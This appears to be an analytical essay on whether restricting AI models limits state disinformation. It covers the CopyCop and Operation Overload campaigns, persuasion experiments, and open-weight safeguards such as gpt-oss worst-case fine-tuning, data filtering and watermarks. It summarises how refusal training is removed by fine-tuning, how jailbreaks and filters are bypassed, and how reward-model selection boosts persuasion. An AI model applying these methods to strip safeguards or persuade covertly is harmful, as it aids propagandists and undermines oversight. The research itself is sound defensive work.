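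The first video attracted few viewers. The third had more than 1.6 million views, over 1.4 million of them from a single post. Recorded Future does not identify the tools used to make any of the videos, so they show that CopyCop survived but not whether it still uses Llama.

Researchers disagree about how much attention the network gets. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) described engagement with the network's posts as minimal. They also noted that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, considered the network's visibility very high. Recorded Future agrees with VIGINUM about the visibility of the invented stories that the network promotes through influencers.

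Separating CopyCop's invented stories from its filler makes the two views easier to reconcile. In 2024 Recorded Future found that the AI-written articles received little promotion on social media. People wrote the stories that spread. One post about Zelensky supposedly buying a former home of King Charles received over 250,000 views in a day. Language models mostly produced filler that hardly anyone read, meant to make the websites look real to anyone who followed a link. Losing access to text models would have hurt this filler more than the main stories, although many of those stories relied on deepfake videos.

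Dougan seems to have gained little. Lyndell describes him in 2026 as short of money and furious with Russia's communications regulator for blocking Telegram and restricting VPNs. Those restrictions also make it harder to reach Western AI services from Russia, which gives propagandists there another reason to run models on their own machines.

### Operation Overload and Flux

Another pro-Russian campaign used an image model with openly released weights, but its operators may never have downloaded it. Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka or Storm-1679, has been active since 2023. Its operators put the logos of real news organisations on fake videos and images, then email journalists and fact-checkers asking them to investigate. An article that labels the material as fake still gives it publicity.

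The Finnish software company Check First and the London nonprofit Reset Tech published a report on the campaign in June 2025. Gilbert explains in the WIRED article *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* how they identified one of the campaign's tools. They ran some of its fake pictures through image-analysis software, including some that supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. For a number of the pictures, the software gave a 99% likelihood that they came from Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. The researchers then used prompts such as "angry Muslim men" to produce very similar images with Flux.

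This is fairly good evidence that the operators used Flux. The 99% figure is the software's confidence, which may differ from its accuracy on such images. The imitation shows only that Flux could have made the originals. Neither test can show where the model was running. Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of some versions and sells access to others. Reset Tech's Aleksandra Atanasova told WIRED that the campaign seemed to use tools available to everyone rather than custom ones. If the operators used a hosted version, its provider could have stopped them.

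The researchers found 230 different items from the year to June 2024 and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025, so monthly output rose to about three and a half times its earlier level. Most of the later items involved AI. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367 over similar periods, and many of them used cloned voices. In one, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. The original footage was about a research prize she had won.

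The researchers credited AI tools with the increase, and they are probably right about much of it. But they had no similar campaign without AI for comparison, and they may also have become better at finding the material.

The operators' emails did not appear to be AI-written. WIRED put the number of emails at up to 170,000 since September 2024, while CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts just over 700. The larger figure is roughly 700 emails multiplied by the 240 known recipients, so it presumably assumes that everyone received every email.

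Black Forest Labs told WIRED that it used several layers of safeguards, including metadata that identifies images as AI-generated, and that preventing misuse would also require help from platforms and authorities. Atanasova said the images her team reviewed contained no metadata. The operators could have removed it or used a copy of Flux that never added it, and some platforms delete metadata when users upload a picture. Such metadata is useful mainly when the person making the image has no reason to hide its origin.

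View counts may overstate the campaign's reach. Videos from 13 TikTok accounts received 3 million views before TikTok demoted the accounts, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found signs that bots had produced much of the apparent interest. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) covers about 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok between April and June 2025. One TikTok post had nearly ten times as many likes as views, and posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like each.

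TikTok and Bluesky also removed over 90% of the posts in ISD's sample, and X removed 73%, up from 20% in the previous quarter. ISD found no substantial genuine engagement with the posts that remained. Removal may have prevented some posts from finding an audience, but the campaign's reliance on bots suggests that few people were interested anyway.

The operators also used AI's language abilities less than one might expect. English accounted for 96% of their posts on X, up from 69% in the previous quarter, even though Moldova was their main target. ISD thought the operators were simplifying production. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found a similar pattern across several AI-assisted campaigns, which became faster and larger but still produced low-quality material and drew small genuine audiences.

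### Substitution and the missing comparison

CopyCop shows that a propaganda network can use a leading company's hosted models, then adopt downloaded ones and keep publishing on a large scale. Even a small open-weight model was apparently good enough for rewriting news articles. Operation Overload is weaker evidence that propagandists can replace hosted models with downloaded ones, because there is no sign that its operators had lost access to another image generator, and they may have used Flux through a hosted service.

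It is less clear that restrictions caused CopyCop's move. Recorded Future does not report that OpenAI had banned the operators first. The Treasury's explanation concerns web-hosting companies rather than AI providers, but it suggests that the operators were planning for the possibility of being cut off. If they expected the same from OpenAI, the threat of a ban may have led them to switch to downloaded models, which OpenAI could not monitor, before it could act.

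We also don't know how much smaller CopyCop would be if Meta had never released Llama 3. The operators could have opened new OpenAI accounts, tried another open-weight model, or used AI from Chinese developers. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that Russia already uses Chinese AI for propaganda about the war.

If every model had been unavailable, they could have returned to copying articles word for word. Judging by the results from DC Weekly, this would have cut their output by roughly 58%, undoing a 2.4-fold increase. The remaining articles would probably have come from fewer sources, but there is no good reason to think that each would have been less persuasive. This estimate assumes that AI caused the whole increase and that losing it would reverse the effect. Withholding only the best models would have achieved less. Experiments can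 test whether those models would have made the articles more persuasive.

A better test would repeat Wack and colleagues' before-and-after comparison for the move from OpenAI's models to Llama, measuring the number of articles, the rate of obvious errors and the attention the articles received. Researchers would need to know when the move happened. Leaked instructions suggested the operators were still using OpenAI's models in March 2024, and the Washington Post reported on the GRU-funded servers that October, but the operators may have moved gradually or used both kinds of model for a while. Dougan's hacked correspondence might narrow the date.

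The hack also shows how investigators can learn about an operation after it leaves a hosted service. It gave them private messages and payment records, much as memos in ChatGPT accounts had revealed how Dark Clark worked. But OpenAI could read those memos while the operation was still running, whereas the payment records from Dougan's devices were at least three years old when the public first saw them.

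## Whether better models persuade better: the experiments

CopyCop's operators switched from OpenAI's hosted models to a small version of Llama and kept publishing. The switch reduced their influence only if OpenAI's models would have written more convincing articles. Likewise, restricting only the strongest models limits the influence of disinformation only if those models are more persuasive than open-weight ones. If they aren't, the restriction does little beyond raising production costs, and Musser's figures suggest that it raises those only slightly.

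Researchers can test this by comparing people who read a model's output, or talk with the model, with people who do neither.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

*How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, by Josh Goldstein and four co-authors, describes an early test using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers took six short articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns originating in Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating each article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three articles on each topic.

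In December 2021, researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of six topics and gave an opinion on the other four without reading about them. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Without reading an article, 24.4% of people agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's versions. GPT-3's unedited articles therefore increased agreement by about 83% as much as the originals did.

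A little human help made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles did not make the intended claim, and leaving them out raised agreement to 45.6%. Better-written prompts raised it to 46.4%. With better prompts and only the best of the three versions on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. But the researchers picked the best versions using the same survey results, so luck probably inflated that figure. A propagandist would also have to run a similar survey to identify the best versions.

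Open-weight models surpassed GPT-3 long ago, so a propagandist who wants articles of this quality doesn't need a restricted model. The experiment doesn't show how much more persuasive a short article can become. Wack and colleagues compared CopyCop's copied articles with its AI-rewritten ones and found no clear difference in persuasiveness either.

### Size, training, prompts and personal data

Conversation gives a model more opportunity to use its abilities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.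 The effects below are in points on this scale.

| Change | Added effect on opinion |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing used in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Open models' replies chosen by a second model trained to predict persuasion | 2.3 |
| Open models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
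| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open-weight models of 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters the same conversational training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing increased the shift in opinion by 1.8 points. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the trend was too weak to distinguish from zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which the researchers believed were considerably larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points. A rule that restricted models above a certain size would therefore be a poor way to keep the most persuasive ones from propagandists.

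A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.3 points. Telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, while telling it to use moral appeals or techniques from door-to-door canvassing lowered it below 8.3. The instruction to use facts and evidence is free and works on any model.

Across the experiments, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but those claims also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

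The persuasion does not seem to have depended on false claims, though. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A safeguard that stops a model from making false claims may therefore leave most of its persuasive ability intact.

### A small open model trained to persuade

The result most relevant to open weights is that persuasion training made the small Llama 3.1 8B at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The model moved opinion by about 6 points before the training and about 9 after it. At 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing, a gain of 3 points is equivalent to roughly a 40-fold increase.

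Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with limited computing power could build very persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on closed models. I think this is probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

The improvement came from a reward model, a model trained to score possible answers. At each turn Llama generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 earlier conversations, so the small open model depended on a large closed one. Fine-tuning Llama directly on about 9,000 persuasive conversations avoided that dependence but didn't make the open models significantly more persuasive.

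A propagandist could try an open-weight model as the scorer. The team did not test this, but it may well work. The propagandist would still need thousands of conversations with people whose opinions had been measured before and after. Paying participants for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000 at £12 an hour, the rate in a later study by some of the same researchers. That is more than most amateurs could afford, though within a government's means.

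This makes the data worth protecting as well as the models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in both studies, does not let researchers share transcripts from the later study with third parties. One reason is that someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasion results to train a persuasive model.

### AI against skilled persuaders

That later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who had strong incentives to persuade. Top performers could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. The study covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

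| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

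AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only matched the coached debaters.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

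Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

This study tested only closed models as AI persuaders, so it does not show that restricting them would leave propagandists with something less persuasive. If the models' advantage comes from producing many claims quickly, open-weight models should share much of it, since they can also write a few hundred words far faster than a person.

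### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

Paid studies guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups.

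For eight weeks, one group of users had a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the survey question about paying everyone $1,500 a month had been a referendum, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by 1, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

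The chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the service. Even then, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. For people who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also a much weaker treatment than the open debate, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212. Users rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

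The tenfold difference is partly due to timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at that rate, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, or four times the covert effect.

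Velez and colleagues ran a separate paid experiment that comes closest to testing the case for restricting the strongest models. Participants had one openly persuasive conversation with either DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, or Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, so the open model had about 69% of the closed model's effect. The margins of error are wide enough that the true gap could be small. Earlier research found Claude Sonnet models more persuasive than those of OpenAI, Google or xAI, so the gap between DeepSeek and other closed models may be narrower.

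### A post has to find a reader

Paid studies skip most of the steps at which a real operation fails. A propagandist's post changes an opinion only if the platform leaves it up and shows it to someone who stops to read it. The post competes with everything else on the screen, and the reader may see a rebuttal soon afterward. It also lacks the back-and-forth that made conversations more persuasive than single messages.

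Differences in reach can be far larger than differences in persuasiveness between models. One of the Rybar operator's posts drew more than 2,600 times as many views as another generated from the same ChatGPT prompt. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o had about twice the effect of Llama 3.1 8B without persuasion training. An operator would therefore nearly always gain more from a more popular account than from a better model.

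### The argument that supply is not the bottleneck

Some researchers go further and doubt that AI's effect on the supply of disinformation matters much. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears of AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation were overblown. The later experiments support their view on personalisation, which added less than half a point. On quality, GPT-3's articles came close to those of human propagandists but did not beat them without selection. AI did increase the number of articles CopyCop published, but most had hardly any readers.

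The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined known uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024. Half of the 78 cases were not deceptive. For each of the 39 that were, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for example with a voice actor or a video editor. Reason quotes their answer as "no more than a few hundred dollars". One video in the collection turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. Similarly, an impressionist could probably have recorded the New Hampshire robocall for not much more than the AI version cost.

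Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the demand for misinformation deserves more attention than the supply. The security researcher Bruce Schneier agreed, writing in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people share misinformation as a form of social signalling. Someone who shares a story for that reason may not care how well a model wrote it.

The cost estimates are convincing for a single fake but less so for a large campaign. At $300 each, the 367 videos from Operation Overload's busier period would have cost about $110,000. A state could still afford that, but it would be a significant expense for a small group. The collection also includes only uses of AI that somebody noticed, so it may miss successful covert ones.

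Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, found that the predicted outsized effects of generative AI did not appear in the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, by someone who had worked on election safety at large technology companies, argues that AI makes false content easier to produce, but that the ways of distributing it have changed little and platforms have yet to fix weaknesses they already know about.

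A disinformation campaign can also do harm without changing anyone's vote. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon considers AI unlikely to swing elections in the near future but worries that it will steadily erode trust in institutions. An experiment that measures opinions on one policy would miss that loss of trust.

### Conversation, agents and chatbots as channels

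Evidence about fake videos may be little help in judging AI that talks to people. A human propagandist can hold only a few conversations at once, while a model can hold thousands. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one, might take over some of the distribution. They could run accounts for months, join discussions, reply to individuals and learn which messages spread. If so, restricting models would hinder distribution as well as writing. But agents would still need accounts that platforms don't remove and people willing to talk to them. Conversations in the British studies lasted a median of 14 minutes in 2026 and an average of 9 in 2025, and nobody has shown that many strangers would talk to a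 propagandist for that long without being paid.

People do choose to talk with commercial chatbots, and propagandists have found ways to get their claims into the chatbots' answers. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and notes that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims.

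The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream outlets barely cover. Both models can search the web, and they drew on Kremlin-aligned websites when few other sources existed. Each model gave 128 answers, and about 70% of them repeated contested or false claims from those sites. The questions targeted gaps in news coverage, so the figure is weak evidence about chatbot answers in general.

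Restricting access does not prevent this, because the propagandist only has to publish a web page. Even a well-guarded commercial model then passes the message on to its users.

Persuasion may also be the wrong measure for some campaigns. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about 11 invented stories that CopyCop spread about Zelensky buying luxuries. They and their colleagues counted posts on X that mentioned Zelensky together with a telltale word such as "yacht" or "Cartier", which had almost never appeared alongside his name before. On average, each story accounted for about 8% of all posts about him in the week after it came out.

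Linvill thinks the Russians want to change what people talk about more than what they believe. By that measure, the campaign did well even if it persuaded nobody. The count presumably includes posts that mocked or debunked the stories, and the researchers chose well-documented stories, which were probably more successful than most. Paid influencers first spread the stories, so a better language model would have added little.

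Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, was similarly undecided two months earlier. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), she accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns affect public opinion.

### Which restrictions would reduce persuasion

Keeping propagandists away from the best closed models would probably make them somewhat less persuasive in open argument. The comparison of DeepSeek with Claude suggests they would lose about a third of their persuasive effect per conversation, though persuasion training could recover some of that. The loss would probably be smaller for posts and short articles. It could grow if companies find better training methods, since the two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than a tenfold increase in computing would predict. Restricting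 access to fine-tuning services and persuasion data may therefore be more worthwhile than restricting access to the most capable model.

Restricting all capable models would do more, at least in principle. It would make little difference to the persuasiveness of articles, because those written by human propagandists are already about as convincing as GPT-3's were. In conversations, operators who switched from models to people would lose 4 to 8 points of persuasive effect and would reach fewer people. At Musser's midpoint wage, a million 14-minute conversations would cost about $1.3 million in staff time if each employee handled one at a time. But nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

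Such a restriction would also take persuasive AI away from people with better purposes, such as small charities and activists who could use it to compete with richer rivals. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than open conversation with AI had on opinions about basic income in their own study.

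Limiting the distribution of disinformation helps whichever model an operator uses, and chatbot companies can now contribute by changing which websites their models rely on. The Global Disinformation Index suggests that they exclude state-run disinformation sites, using a regularly updated list. Limiting distribution is least effective in private messaging, where platforms see little of what people write and long persuasive conversations are most likely. Model quality matters most there, so the most useful next experiment would compare how well open and closed models persuade people through messages they are free to ignore.

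## Building safeguards into open weights: gpt-oss and filtered training data

Any restriction on a downloaded model has to be included in the download. Most developers train their open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, and some also supply a separate filter or set conditions in the licence. A person who has the weights can get around all of these measures.

Further training can undo a trained refusal, and people can remove such safeguards quickly and cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. A propagandist may not need to do this work, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. CopyCop's operators may have downloaded one of these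 models.

A filter is a separate program that checks a model's prompts and outputs. Customers cannot disable it when the model runs on the provider's computers, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Filters still help honest businesses prevent accidents. A licence does little against covert operators because the developer rarely knows who they are.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

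In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in two sizes. The larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller needs only 16 gigabytes, which many personal computers have. An operation like CopyCop could probably afford the hardware for either.

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Before the company decided whether to release the larger gpt-oss model, they therefore trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing,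 but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology problems, with expert data and a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

In biology, they compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests another open model came close. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran further tests, found the retrained gpt-oss about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528.

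In cybersecurity, the retrained model was compared only with o3. It scored lower on the competition challenges, and neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. Equal training would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead, which makes their conclusion more cautious.

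OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also judged that the release would add little to what existing open models could do, and it published the weights.

OpenAI's study did not include training the model to produce disinformation. The company's risk framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and the study covered the first two areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes disinformation in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. The test grouped disinformation with abuse and hate. The larger model avoided unsafe answers 99.3% of the time and the smaller one 98.2%.

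OpenAI ran this test on the released models with their refusals intact. The scores therefore indicate how gpt-oss responds to users who have not altered its training, and are almost no help in judging what a propagandist could do after altering it.

A proper test of disinformation might not have changed the decision. Open-weight models could already write persuasive articles, so a test would probably have found little marginal risk in English. The result is less certain in other languages. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, the larger gpt-oss scored 85.9% in Spanish, compared with 91.1% for o3, but only 72.3% in Swahili, compared with 86.0%. The test did not measure writing, but the wider gap in Swahili suggests that how far an open model trails a closed one depends heavily on the audience's language. A disinformation test could have measured persuasion in each language before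 and after training the model as an attacker would.

### A rising baseline

When each new model is compared with those already available, a series of small steps can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing. The staged release of GPT-2 had the same problem, but here each developer's releases also raise the baseline for all the others. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the standard a "moving target".

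OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. During testing, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found that these newer models had largely closed the gap with gpt-oss in biology. Whether gpt-oss counted as an advance might therefore have depended on when the comparison was made.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could raise risk to high or critical levels even if no single release added much, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold is an absolute standard because it does not change when a competitor publishes a model. This works well for biology and cybersecurity, but the framework had no such threshold for disinformation. The only check on a release there would be a comparison with existing models, if the developer made one at all.

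Özcan and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had judged its own model without outside oversight. This objection is mostly fair. OpenAI consulted METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations about its methods, but it made the final decision itself. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable evaluation. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported training it adversarially before release.

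How fast the baseline rises depends on how closely open models follow hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the date on which a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag shrinks when a new open model is released, then grows until the next release. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November.

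Other estimates are longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at about a year, using data from 2025, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cited an average of about four months. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months. These sources used different tests, which partly explains the apparent fall from a year to three months. They also all exclude anything closed developers have built but not released.

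The three-month gap is an estimate for general ability. There may be no meaningful gap for rewriting news articles, since a small Llama model was apparently good enough for CopyCop in 2025.

### Removing knowledge before training

OpenAI had also tried to keep some hazardous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering the training text and cutting several biology datasets by about half. This had little visible effect, since the model did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology data.

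The same month, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) described a more thorough attempt in *Deep Ignorance*. They reasoned that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, where an attacker can recover it, while a model not trained on text about a subject would have no such knowledge to recover.

The researchers worked at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They compiled a list of terms that are common in texts on dangerous biology. A program searched every training document for these terms and set aside those containing at least two. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all of these documents, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, they used a small language model to classify some of them and kept those it labeled harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

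The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters. To avoid working with dangerous information, they tested the models on less harmful biology questions that specialists had written as a substitute. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered ones. When the researchers withheld the multiple-choice options and scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

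The main test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the kind of text that had been filtered out, using about 300 million tokens over up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The models still resisted, whereas attackers could typically undo earlier defences within a few hundred steps.

This is a large relative improvement but still a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think the shortage of suitable text may be the greater barrier. Their attack used a specialist collection of 24,453 documents. Producing the collection and its test questions had cost more than $200,000. An attacker seeking real weapons knowledge might find suitable text even harder to obtain.

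Filtering also failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. The filtered models could use a scientific abstract that contained the answer nearly as well as the unfiltered ones could. Another defence, applied after training, prevented this, but no model withstood further training combined with such a prompt. The models were small and fairly weak, and the tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

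Later studies disagree about how much protection filtering gives. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may largely be an artefact of how the model is represented. Their experiments cast doubt on step counts as a measure of safety, but cover too short a period of retraining to show that filtering is useless. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that training protein models on the removed data restored almost all of their lost ability, though this took more resources for larger models.

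Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a promising result in *DETER*. They filtered out medical text, then periodically used some of it during training to push the model away from medical knowledge. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to bring its predictions of medical text up to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from about threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But 2 million tokens is very little text, and nobody has shown that the trend continues in models large enough to interest a serious attacker.

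Developers have also lacked a common way to compare defences. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced what it describes as the first shared benchmark and tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Even with a benchmark, outsiders often cannot tell what a developer filtered out. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

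### Why propaganda is hard to filter

O'Brien and colleagues asked why filtering seemed to work for biology when other researchers had got poor results from filtering toxic text. They suspect the difference is in what the model has to learn. Technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests from many sources, because it needs no precise knowledge.

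Propaganda is much closer to the second case. It relies on writing, translation and argument, which a model learns from nearly all of its training data. DC Weekly's operators wanted existing news stories rewritten with a different slant. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove news reports, opinion columns, political speeches and advertisements from the data, and the resulting model would be of little use.

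A filter could remove only knowledge, and the operator also supplies that. A false story about a politician's yacht is new, so no model knows it in advance and the operator has to put it in the prompt. Filtered models could use biology from a prompt, and there is no reason to expect them to have more trouble with an invented story. An attacker would also have data for further training, since state media publish their articles free of charge.

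A developer could still filter known propaganda sites out of the training data. This might make a model less likely to repeat their claims to ordinary users, which is worthwhile even though it would not stop an operator who asks for those claims.

### Watermarks in the weights

If a developer cannot prevent a model from writing propaganda, it may be able to make the output recognisable. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each new token. It then slightly raises the probability of every token in one half. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count how often the favoured tokens appear.

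Watermarks are better at identifying articles than short comments. About half the tokens in human writing are ones the watermark favours. If the share in watermarked text is 65%, a 200-token watermarked passage will contain about 130 favoured tokens, compared with about 100 in human text. Fewer than one human passage in 50,000 would contain that many. A 40-token watermarked social media post will contain about 26, compared with about 20 in human text, and about one human post in 25 would contain at least that many.

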